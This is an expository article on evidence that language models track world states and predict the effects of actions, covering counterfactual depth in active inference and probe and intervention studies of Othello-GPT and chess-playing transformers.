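# Evidence that language models track world states and predict the effects of actions

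## States, actions and what counterfactual depth requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. In its basic training, it learns to predict how enormous amounts of text continue, without being given a separate description of what the text is about. But a good prediction often depends on the situation in the text, such as who holds the key, which square a game piece is on, or whether the door is still locked. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for a record of such situations, usually called a world model, inside language models and in their answers.

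Some authors use "world model" strictly, to mean an internal record that a researcher can find in the network and alter. Others require only that the model's outputs match those that a correct picture of the world would produce. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, uses the term for anything that has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule connecting them.

Some theories that explain the mind through prediction hold that a conscious system must represent what would follow from actions it might take. This is called counterfactual depth, and it requires much more than a record of what has happened.

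### A cup in a sink

A cup stands in a sink under a tap. Somebody can run the tap for ten seconds or leave it off. The state of this small world is everything about it that settles what can happen next. Whether the cup holds water belongs to the state, and so does which way up it stands, because water runs off an upturned cup. Its colour does not. That leaves three states and two actions. The change from one state to the next is a transition, and the transition function T gives the next state s′ for each state s and action a, so that s′ = T(s, a):

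| State now | Run the tap | Leave it off |
|---|---|---|
| upright, empty | upright, full | upright, empty |
| upright, full | upright, full | upright, full |
| upside down | upside down | upside down |

Only one of the six entries is a dynamic transition, meaning that it changes the state, and the other five are static. A system that always answered "nothing changes" would therefore score five out of six without understanding taps, which is a reason to look at the two kinds of transition separately. Where outcomes are uncertain, T gives a probability for each possible next state. Applying T repeatedly to its own results produces a rollout, a chain of predicted states.

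One can ask whether a system represents the current state, whether it can predict what a given action would change, and whether it compares the possible actions before one is taken.

State tracking means determining the current state from a record of past events. Suppose Mara empties a cup, turns it upside down, answers the phone and then turns the cup upright again. A system that concludes the cup is upright and empty has tracked its state, whether it updated the state after each event or worked it out from the full record at the end.

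Action-conditioned prediction means predicting the next state for a specified action, so that different actions get different predictions wherever the table lists different outcomes. Stories in which a tap runs over a cup mostly end with a full cup, so a system could answer "full" without tracking the cup's state. That answer is wrong if the cup is upturned, so good tests vary the state as well as the action.

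To compare two actions, a system must predict where each one leads and choose between them based on those predictions. Sensible behaviour is weak evidence that a system does this, because a fixed rule such as "if the cup is empty, run the tap" usually picks the right action without predicting anything. A perfect simulator of the sink does not compare actions either if it only returns the next state for whichever action a user types in, because the user then makes the comparison.

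### Where the idea of counterfactual depth comes from

Active inference is a framework in theoretical neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of keeping an organism's model and its observations in agreement. The model is generative, meaning that it gives a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world produce observations. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), which is large when the model gave o a low probability.

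Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a small set of characteristic states. He argues that they must therefore act, on average, to keep surprise low, and that every biological process then counts as a kind of inference. Since this includes viruses and natural selection, he distinguishes conscious creatures by how far their models extend into the future, which he calls temporal thickness. Consequences come after actions, so only a system with such a model can infer them. The further ahead the model extends, the more possible outcomes there are. With two options at each step, ten steps give 1,024 sequences. *Conscious active inference I* similarly treats depth as the length of time and the number of possible trajectories an agent can consider.

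Friston also requires selection, since a creature can do only one thing at a time. Evolution selects among competing organisms, but each of the systems Friston describes selects among its own possible actions. It can "simulate multiple futures, under different actions" and takes the action with the least surprising outcome. This is the comparison ability from the sink example, and it presupposes the other two.

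*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) illustrates what counterfactual depth requires with three imaginary creatures. All are loosely modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*, which either swims straight on or tumbles into a random new direction. The simplest creature compares its latest nutrient reading with the previous one, swims on if conditions are improving and tumbles otherwise. It models nothing beyond the present moment. The second creature has a daily clock and a hierarchical model in which slow regularities give context to fast ones, so it can slow its metabolism before the cold of night arrives. The most elaborate creature can work out what it would sense if it tumbled in a world with much scattered sunlight, where exposure is dangerous, and what it would sense if it tumbled in a shadier one. It can then weigh those results by how closely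 each world resembles the actual one.

Corcoran and colleagues count only this last creature as cognitive. The creature with the clock is the instructive case for language models. It has a structured model of its surroundings and often anticipates correctly, but it never compares courses of action. A system can therefore predict well what comes next without having counterfactual depth in their sense. Their criterion is for cognition, not consciousness, and other researchers dispute it even as a test of cognition. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* contrasts it with a rival view within active inference, held by Sims and Kiverstein, that predictive regulation of the body (allostasis) is enough for cognition.

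### Predictions under each policy, then a choice

Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) set out the mathematics in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*. In simplified notation, a policy π is a course of action, p(o | s) is the probability of an observation in a given state, and p(s′ | s, π) is the transition function in probabilistic form. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution p(o | C) over the observations it would like to make. The agent then proceeds as follows.

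1. From the observations so far, it infers how probable each current state is, q(s).
2. For each policy it carries q(s) forward through the transition probabilities, which gives q(s′ | π), and derives the observations to expect: q(o | π) = Σ p(o | s′) q(s′ | π), summed over the states s′.
3. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G(π) = risk + ambiguity − novelty, added up over the time steps the policy covers.
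4. It turns the scores into probabilities, q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)), where the sum runs over all policies π′, and draws its next action from them.

Risk is the distance between expected and preferred observations, Σ q(o | π) ln [q(o | π) / p(o | C)]. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Switching on the light in a dark room reduces it. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about how its own model works, and it is subtracted because the agent favors policies with a low G.

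Suppose an agent wants a full cup, with preferences of 0.9 for seeing water in it and 0.1 for seeing none. Suppose also that it sees clearly and has nothing left to learn, so that only risk counts. If the cup is upright and empty, running the tap is certain to put water in it, and G is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Leaving the tap off gives a G of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The formula in step 4 then gives running the tap a probability of 0.9. If the cup is upside down, neither policy puts water in it, so the scores are equal and the agent is indifferent. Inferring q(s) is state tracking, and computing q(o | π) is action-conditioned prediction. The agent then uses the scores to compare the policies. If it mistakes an upside-down cup for an upright one, it will probably run the tap without filling the cup, even if it carries out the later steps correctly.

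Writing down such equations for a system does not show that anything in the system computes them. Corcoran and colleagues point out that an organism's behaviour can fit a description in terms of minimising free energy without the organism implementing any such computation. The same applies to a language model whose choices look planned.

### Friston's notion and Seth's

In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, Seth (2014) uses "counterfactual" for another purpose. He wants to explain why people who look at a tomato experience a solid object with a back, although they see only the front. He proposes that the brain's generative model encodes how sensory input would change under many possible actions, including ones the person never performs. The wider the range of actions, the more the object seems to be really there, a quality he calls perceptual presence. A painted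 pipe lacks it because no movement by the viewer would reveal its far side. He extends the idea to synesthesia, in which a letter, for example, can evoke a colour. Such colours can be vivid without seeming to belong to the world, and he hypothesizes that the models behind them are counterfactually poor.

Friston suggests that Seth may be using "counterfactual" for rival hypotheses about the present state of affairs, while he himself reserves it for what has not yet happened. This fits Seth's 2014 paper only loosely, since the models there are explicitly conditional on possible actions. The two differ more clearly on the role of predictions. Friston treats them as a basis for choosing among policies, while Seth holds that their range makes us experience an object as present, whether or not a choice follows. Someone can experience a tomato as present without any urge to walk around it. A system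 with a wide repertoire of action-conditioned predictions but no mechanism for choosing would therefore come close to Seth's description without meeting Friston's requirements.

Critics have objected to Seth's proposal as an account of perception. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, objects to placing the relevant mastery in the head and would shift the emphasis to what the world contributes. Replying to another critic, Seth granted that he had not clearly distinguished experiencing something as an object from experiencing it as present.

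Counterfactual depth is not sufficient for consciousness in any of these accounts, so a language model that passed every test of it would have met only one condition among several. Friston comes nearest to equating the two when he writes that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". But "my" presupposes a system that maintains itself by returning to its characteristic states, acts on a world that acts back on it, and has a model that includes the consequences of its own acts. For self-consciousness, he also requires a model that can tell self from other, and *Consciousness in active inference* likewise builds on self-modelling. Whyte and colleagues treat the selective sampling of the world that active inference describes as necessary but not sufficient for a change in conscious content. They allow for creatures that follow active inference without being conscious,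 and they hold that a theory of consciousness needs a further criterion to separate conscious states from unconscious ones. The preferences in their equations also include bodily set points, such as a stable temperature, for which a language model has no obvious counterpart.

### Described actions and the model's own

Friston's condition concerns what a system's own actions would bring about, but much of the evidence on language models concerns other people's actions described in text. If a model is given the sentence "Mara runs the tap" and correctly predicts a full cup, it has predicted the result of Mara's action. This leaves open whether the model represents the consequences of its own actions, which are outputs that themselves have effects.

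Dubois formally defines what a language model does, as opposed to what it describes. Let V be the vocabulary, the finite set of tokens (words and word fragments) from which the model builds text. The state s is the whole sequence of tokens so far, the only kind of action a is choosing one token from V, and the transition function T(s, a) adds that token to the end of the sequence. The network supplies the policy, which gives the probability of choosing each token next. On this reading, language models are a heavily restricted case of world models. Their states are sequences of discrete tokens, whereas a general world model may use any representation. They act one token at a time and derive the state from the text at each step instead of storing it as an explicit variable. They also learn from raw text, whereas a general world model learns from triples of state, action and next state. Dubois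 estimates that there are about 10¹³ tokens of internet text, but only about 10⁹ recorded samples that show observations before and after an action.

This definition is sound, but it makes the transition trivial. Appending a token works the same way for the best model and for a network with random weights, so having this transition function is no evidence of any ability. The definition also leaves out the cup, since "Mara runs the tap" makes the string four or five tokens longer whichever way up the cup stands. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and looks for the richer state inside the network, with models trained on Othello moves as the cleanest example.

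The reading also leaves out effects beyond the text. Developers now routinely connect language models to software that executes their outputs, for instance as a search query, a command to delete a file or a move in a text game. The appended tokens then do not determine what happens next, because the file may be protected or the game may reject the move. For such outputs, the transition function is as complicated as the environment, and an action's effect is as distinct from its description as it is for Mara.

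A model writing a story falls between these two cases. It may itself produce the words "Mara runs the tap". It selected those tokens, so it acted in Dubois's sense, but the water runs only in the story, and whether the cup fills depends on what the model writes next. A prediction that the cup will be full is therefore partly a prediction about the model's own later output. Experiments in which a separate program records the true state avoid this problem.

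### What next-token training asks for

During pretraining, the network must assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The penalty is −ln p(x), where x is the token that came next, and training adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce the average penalty. Nobody labels the texts with the states they describe. If the network comes to represent whether a cup is upside down, it does so because this helps it predict words such as "empty".

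The penalty has the same form as surprise in active inference, but the resemblance can mislead. Friston distinguishes systems that only minimise surprise about what arrives from systems that minimise the surprise they expect to follow from each of their possible actions, and only the second kind has the counterfactual depth he is interested in. Next-token training produces the first kind of minimisation. The text is already written, so the network's outputs can't change what comes next, and nothing requires it to compare possible actions. The ability may still develop, since the network learns to continue texts in which people plan and compare. Developers also usually train a model further by scoring whole answers or the results of whole tasks, and its outputs do have consequences then. But the basic objective gives a direct reason to expect state tracking, a somewhat weaker reason to expect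 prediction of the effects of actions, and little reason to expect comparison between actions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and another step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. If the network has a record of the cup while it processes a text, that record must be in the activations.

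### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For the cup, the researcher would write several thousand short stories with known endings, run them through the network, and save the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position. The simplest probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and classifies the cup as upside down when w·h + b is greater than zero. The researcher fits it on some of the stories and measures its accuracy on the rest.

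High accuracy means little without a comparison, because the probe itself is trained. Even a transformer with random weights passes information about its input words into its activations. If a story contains the phrase "upside down", a probe may detect traces of that phrase, or even work out the state by combining several such traces. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe scores 95 per cent on the trained network and 90 on the untrained one, most of the success comes from the input and the probe, and only the difference can be credited to what the network learned. This baseline matters more for powerful probes, because they can compute more of the state themselves.

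A probe can beat the baseline by a wide margin even if the network does not use the information. The researcher adds the probe's weights, and no part of the network itself may respond to the pattern they detect. The network's encoding of the cup's orientation could be a by-product of some other computation and have no influence on the next word.

To test whether this record has a causal role, researchers change the activations and let the remaining layers run on the altered values. For instance, they might shift h along the direction w until the probe's output changes from "upright" to "upside down". If the text has Mara run the tap and the network's most likely continuation switches from "full" to "empty", the record has a causal role. In control tests, a shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect, and an edit to the cup should not change the predictions about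 Mara's phone call. Large edits can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, so disrupting the output proves little by itself. A specific change predicted in advance is much harder to explain as damage to the network's processing.

A probe's failure to find a state is also ambiguous. The researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or position, the network may encode the state in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, or the probe may have had too few examples. The network may also compute the state only when a question requires it, since attention can reach back to the relevant sentences at any later point. A probe applied before the question would then find nothing, even though the model could answer correctly. A null result is stronger evidence that the state is absent when researchers have varied the layer, position and type of probe, and when the model also answers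 incorrectly.

In this form the method tests state tracking, since the probe reads the current state and the intervention replaces it with another. To show that a model compares possible actions, researchers would need to find the predicted outcomes of at least two actions in its activations before it commits to one. Editing one of those outcomes would also have to change which action the model takes.

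## Board positions inside models trained on Othello moves

A short program can compute the exact state of a board game after every move, so researchers can check a network's internal record of the board square by square. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and then searched its activations for the board state, which was not included in the training data. Most later studies examine the same network or close copies of it.

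### The rules and the network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc lands on an empty square and encloses at least one enemy disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player without a legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

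In Othello, the state is the contents of the 64 squares plus whose turn it is, and an action is the choice of a square. Every move adds a disc and flips at least one. Discs never leave the board, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but not who owns the discs on them. A disc may flip several times, and whether it flips depends on who owned the discs around it at that moment, which depends on earlier flips.

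Othello-GPT has eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each token starts as a random vector, so the network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games in which both sides played random legal moves. The best possible prediction in these games gives every legal move the same probability, so skill at Othello doesn't help. They trained a second network on human championship games, in which the moves do follow a strategy. This set was far smaller, with about 140,000 games including those held back for testing.

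On new games, the network trained on random play gave an illegal move as its top prediction in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To test whether memorised games could explain the low error rate, Li and colleagues removed all games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of the tree of possible games. A new network trained on 20 million of the remaining games still made errors in only 0.02 per cent of positions. Some of the test boards may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network sees only the moves, and it had not seen those sequences.

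These error rates count only the top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves and averaged the total over 1,000 games. It is small early on and grows with the move number, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. So the network has learned the rules very well but imperfectly.

### Reading the board with probes

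Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum, did badly, getting 20.4 per cent of squares wrong even at the best layer. On an untrained network they got 26.7 to 28.9 per cent wrong, depending on the layer. Two-layer probes, which compute intermediate values and then combine them, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the network's seventh layer, against 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. The probes' extra power hardly helped on the untrained network, so it does not explain the improvement. In the championship network, the two-layer probes were wrong at least 9.4 per cent of the time.

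Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the disc labels, from black and white to "mine" for the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent. A linear probe then classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the seventh layer and 90.9 per cent at the first. Always guessing the most likely contents of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the network and reached 99.5 per cent with the same labels.

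Two moves show why the labels matter. With rows lettered A to H and columns numbered 1 to 8, Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and flips it to black. White replies at C4, which encloses the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and flips it to white.

| Square | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
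|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| E4 | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |

The disc on E5 did not flip, but its label changed, while the disc on D4 flipped and kept its label. This labeling suits the network's task, though it looks awkward to a human observer, because the same rule applies whichever player is to move. A square is legal if it is empty and, in some direction, is followed by one or more "yours" discs and then a "mine" disc. With black and white as labels, the network would need two versions of that rule and a way to switch between them.

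The example also explains why Li's linear probes failed. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a probe for black must output "black" when the disc is "mine" and Black is to move, or when it is "yours" and White is to move. Whether "mine" means black or white therefore depends on whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot account for this because it computes a weighted sum, in which each input always pushes the result in the same direction. A two-layer probe can. The linear probes missed a simple record of the board because they were trained to find black and white rather than "mine" and "yours".

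### Editing one square

To find out whether the network uses this board in its predictions, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations as follows.

1. They fed the network a partial game and used the probe to read the board B from its activations.
2. They picked a square and changed its contents, which gave a board B′ that differed from B in that square alone. A program listed the legal moves on B′.
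3. They adjusted the activation vector x at the latest move in small steps, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, until the probe reported B′. Here L is the penalty for a probe reading that differs from B′, and α sets the size of the step.
4. They let the next layer run on the altered vector, made the same edit to its result, and continued in this way to the last layer.
5. They took the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′. They then counted the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it.

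Without the edit, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when measured against B′, because they were predictions for another board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12 over 1,000 cases. The list of predicted moves has a fixed length, so each wrong move also leaves out a right one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of cases had any errors.

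The repetition in step 4 mattered. In one case that Li and colleagues illustrate, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the sixth layer flipped it back, presumably because attention still brought in unaltered information from earlier moves. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc stayed flipped.

In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a board that no legal game can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what follows such a board from its training games, so the result is hard to explain by recall. It suggests that the later layers compute legal moves from the contents of the squares, regardless of the earlier moves.

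The new labels make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation vector at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced errors from 2.723 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited several squares at once and again found almost no errors. To test whether the 192 directions (64 squares with three possible labels each) have anything in common, they built a probe that learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a map from the activations to a matrix B. The probe scores each label on each square as rᵀBf. It has about 58 per cent as many weights as the plain linear probe and also reaches 99 per cent accuracy, and the plain probe's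 directions can be recovered from the new probe's weights. The network therefore represents the board by combining a code for each square with a code for each label, rather than as 192 unrelated facts.

Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation one layer at a time in networks of different sizes. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes are about as accurate there as anywhere. A one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time and also contained a linearly readable board, but editing that board did not change its predictions, which shows that a probe can read a state the network does not use. Four layers with one attention head each were enough for the board representation to affect predictions.

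### How the network computes the board

To work out the board, a person would replay the game from the start, flipping discs after every move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for 60 moves, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the preceding moves. If the network computed the board after move 30 by updating the finished board after move 29, the new board would be ready one layer later than the old one, and a full game would need about 60 layers.

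Nanda and colleagues traced parts of the model's computation. Attention in the first layer copies information about all the moves played so far into the current vector, after which a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. For ownership, some attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves. This fits a model that records squares as "mine" and "yours".

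The network's activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe identifies these discs with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed flips and false alarms). The researchers picked a flipped disc and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations. The predictions then mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped, with 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit. This is the closest thing to a representation of a transition that researchers have found inside Othello-GPT, because it encodes the difference between two successive states, although the move that caused the difference has already been played.

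In the second half of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the whole board, reversing the earlier order. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe reads the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the network's final step, applied early, ranks all the legal moves above the illegal ones. The reversal appears from about move 30 and becomes more common towards the end. It also occurs when the probe has to be right only about the squares that make the moves legal, or about only 90 per cent of the board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may need only a cruder cue, such as enemy discs around an empty square.

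The board representation still influences the network's predictions late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits in positions after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. Hazineh and colleagues, who edited single layers, found weaker effects late in the game and suspect that the network then relies on surface statistics. Both results could occur if the network runs a shortcut alongside the board computation, since editing every layer could override the shortcut where editing one layer does not. The probes also read the board less accurately in endgames. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network tracks the board poorly because it has a shortcut, or uses a shortcut because it tracks the board poorly.

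### Many local rules or one update rule

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) give their best guess that the network combines many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. They argue that it has probably not learned anything as compact as Othello's own update rule, which fits in two sentences and applies to every square.

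One example from Lin and colleagues is a neuron (a single unit in a layer) early in the network. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A disc on A4 tends to capture the discs below it, so this is often right, but not always. When the neuron fires wrongly, the network needs more layers to arrive at the correct contents. The researchers also found specialised neurons on the output side, in the middle and later layers. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and these neurons respond to small groups of patterns, all favouring the same move. Such neurons in three of the layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares, for example, are almost never legal early on.

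In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how strongly the neuron responds. Trees with at most four questions in a row described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they deleted the neurons, accuracy dropped sharply. They also switched off the neurons for one pattern in positions where that pattern made a move legal. Excluding moves to squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent where a different pattern made the move legal. The tenfold difference confirms that these neurons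 do what the trees describe. However, in more than nine cases out of ten the move kept at least 1 per cent of its former probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising it. Singh and colleagues mention that their trees do not capture circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move.

Several readers replied in the comments to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the contrast between rules and an algorithm may be misleading. A normal program that checks for legal moves loops over the squares and runs the same local test on each. If a machine runs all these tests at once, they look like many small, unrelated checks, even though a short description generates them all. Another reply concerns the network's limited depth. The network can't use its own finished boards from earlier moves, so it has to work with partly computed ones, and rules that are usually right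 and correct one another may be close to the best it can do in eight layers. Lin and colleagues do not rule out that the network also contains a single succinct algorithm.

For state tracking, how a model computes the board matters less than whether the board is right. A system that stored the six-entry table for the cup in the sink would have the cup's whole transition function. But the form of the computation does affect where to expect mistakes. A general update rule works on any board, whereas rules learned from typical games may fail on boards where the usual regularities do not hold. The edits to unreachable boards are evidence against a serious failure of this kind, at least in the step from the board to the legal moves. They give little evidence about the step from the moves to the board, because the edits bypass it. One test for weaknesses in that step uses different move orders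 that lead to the same board, and Cao and colleagues report from earlier work that the championship-trained network fails it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes a distinction that helps describe this middle position. It separates state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model tracks the changing facts of a situation, from principled understanding, in which a compact circuit connects those facts. If Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT has a good deal of state-of-the-world understanding but little principled understanding.

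Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards in the two games. The networks still used nearly the same directions in their activations to represent the contents of squares in both games, and edits made with a probe from one game worked almost as well in the other. Chawla and colleagues also found a signal in the middle layers that identifies the game. Altering this signal changed which rules the network applied to a list of moves that is possible in both games, while a matched control edit did not. The network therefore seems to represent the board separately from the rules it uses to update it, although those rules may still be local.

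Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and compared how far the activation vector shifted from each move to the next with the shifts in legal games. A score based on these shifts ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. For moves to an empty square that enclosed nothing, the figure was about 76 per cent. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a move is illegal, but the evidence is only correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave the causal test to future work.

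### What agreement between seven models measures

The results so far come from small networks trained from scratch on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and highly similar board features across the models. They conclude that the models learn the layout of the board.

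The 99 per cent is not comparable with the probe accuracies above, because Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' features with each other and did not compare them with the true contents of the board. The features could therefore match without representing the board correctly. The models all learn from the same kind of games, in which neighbouring squares tend to become playable at related times, and this regularity alone could give them similar features for similar squares. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games and still often predicted illegal moves.

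At most, the study shows that models learn the board's layout, meaning which squares are next to each other. The layout never changes during a game, so a model could learn it perfectly without tracking which player owns D4 after the second move. The study is therefore good evidence that different architectures learn similar regularities from lists of moves, but the probes and edits on Othello-GPT are much stronger evidence that models track the state of the board.

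### Moves already played and moves still open

All the board probes described here decode the position after the moves in the input. Together with the edits, they show that Othello-GPT tracks the board state and uses it. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" in this sense, to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, and they distinguish it from a model that predicts the next state for a given action.

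The network's task is to name legal next moves, and a move is legal only if it would flip at least one disc. The network can determine this from the current board, without action-conditioned prediction, because one enclosed line of discs is enough to make a move legal. After Black's C5 in the example, C4 is legal for White because the disc below it on D4 is "yours" and the next one, on E4, is "mine". To predict the board after the move, the network would have to find every enclosed line in all eight directions and flip all the discs in them.

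Two of the experiments come somewhat closer to testing unplayed moves. Hazineh and colleagues took partial games and ran the network on two possible next moves for each. They then edited the activations for one continuation to encode the board produced by the other, and edits in the middle layers changed the predictions accordingly. Although the two boards are alternatives, the researchers had added each move to the input before the network computed the resulting board. Yuan and Søgaard had their models generate two moves in a row, where the second is legal only on the board that the first creates. But a model that writes one token at a time already has the first move in its input when it generates the second.

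A more direct test would apply a probe before the next move and try to read the board that each legal move would produce. The score should count only the discs that the move would flip, because a probe could copy the unchanged discs from the current position. Researchers would also need to intervene on the model's activations to rule out the possibility that the probe computes the flips itself.

Even a positive result would not show that the network compares actions. Training on random games doesn't reward comparing outcomes, because no legal move in them is better than another. The network trained on championship games is a better candidate. Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time to measure how much each network's top prediction depends on them. Few squares beyond those that make the move legal had much influence in the network trained on random games, but many did in the championship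 network. This would be expected if the championship network looked ahead to the consequences of its moves, but also if it had only learned from good players which squares to take in which kinds of position.

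## Board positions and player skill in chess models

Researchers can use chess to repeat the Othello experiments on games played by people. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model tracks the board by looking at its predicted moves instead of using probes. Their notation gives a move's starting square and then its destination, so f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. If the record stops after "f1", the model has to predict a destination for the piece on that square.

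### Destinations as evidence about the board

In one example, the players have made six moves: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6. White has a bishop on f1, and since the pawn has left e2, the bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If a model continues "f1" with g1, it has probably not identified the piece as a bishop, because bishops move diagonally. If it continues with g2, it has failed to account for White's pawn on that square.

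Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 200,000 human games and tested it on 1,000 new positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game. When they prompted it with the piece that the player moved next, its top prediction was a legal destination 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent for other pieces that could have moved. For a network trained on 15,000 games, the corresponding figures were 74.0 and 65.5 per cent.

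The prompts with other pieces concern moves that nobody made, but as in Othello, the current board is enough to answer them.

A second test measured more directly whether the model could locate the pieces. During training, the researchers inserted a letter for the type of piece before some of the moves, such as N for a knight. At test time, they gave the model the record of a game followed by one of these letters, and it had to name a square holding a piece of that type. It named the square of a movable piece of the right type and colour in every case when the letter matched the type that moved next in the game, and in 99.6 per cent of cases for other types.

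The network needed the full record of the game to predict legal destinations well. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the share of legal destinations fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent in a network trained on 50,000 games. With 200,000 training games, the drop was smaller, from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent.

These results do not depend on a probe, so a probe cannot explain the model's success. However, they do not show how the network stores the board position, or whether editing the stored position would change the model's moves.

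### Deleting a piece from the network's board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, addressed both questions. He trained two transformers, with 25 and 50 million weights, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They read the games character by character in standard chess notation, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation contains less information about each move than the one Toshniwal and colleagues used. "Nf3" shows that a knight moved to f3 but not from which square, so a reader can only tell that g1 is now empty by knowing where the knights were and how they move.

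The larger network's moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one's 99.6 per cent. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games for memorisation and found that, by the tenth turn, none matched any game in the training data.

His linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 classes. He labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", as Nanda and colleagues had done for Othello. The best probe on the larger network classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, against 74.7 per cent on an untrained copy. The untrained figure looks high because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and empty squares are the easiest to classify. On the player's own bishops, the F1 score was 0.998 for the trained network and 0.475 for the untrained one.

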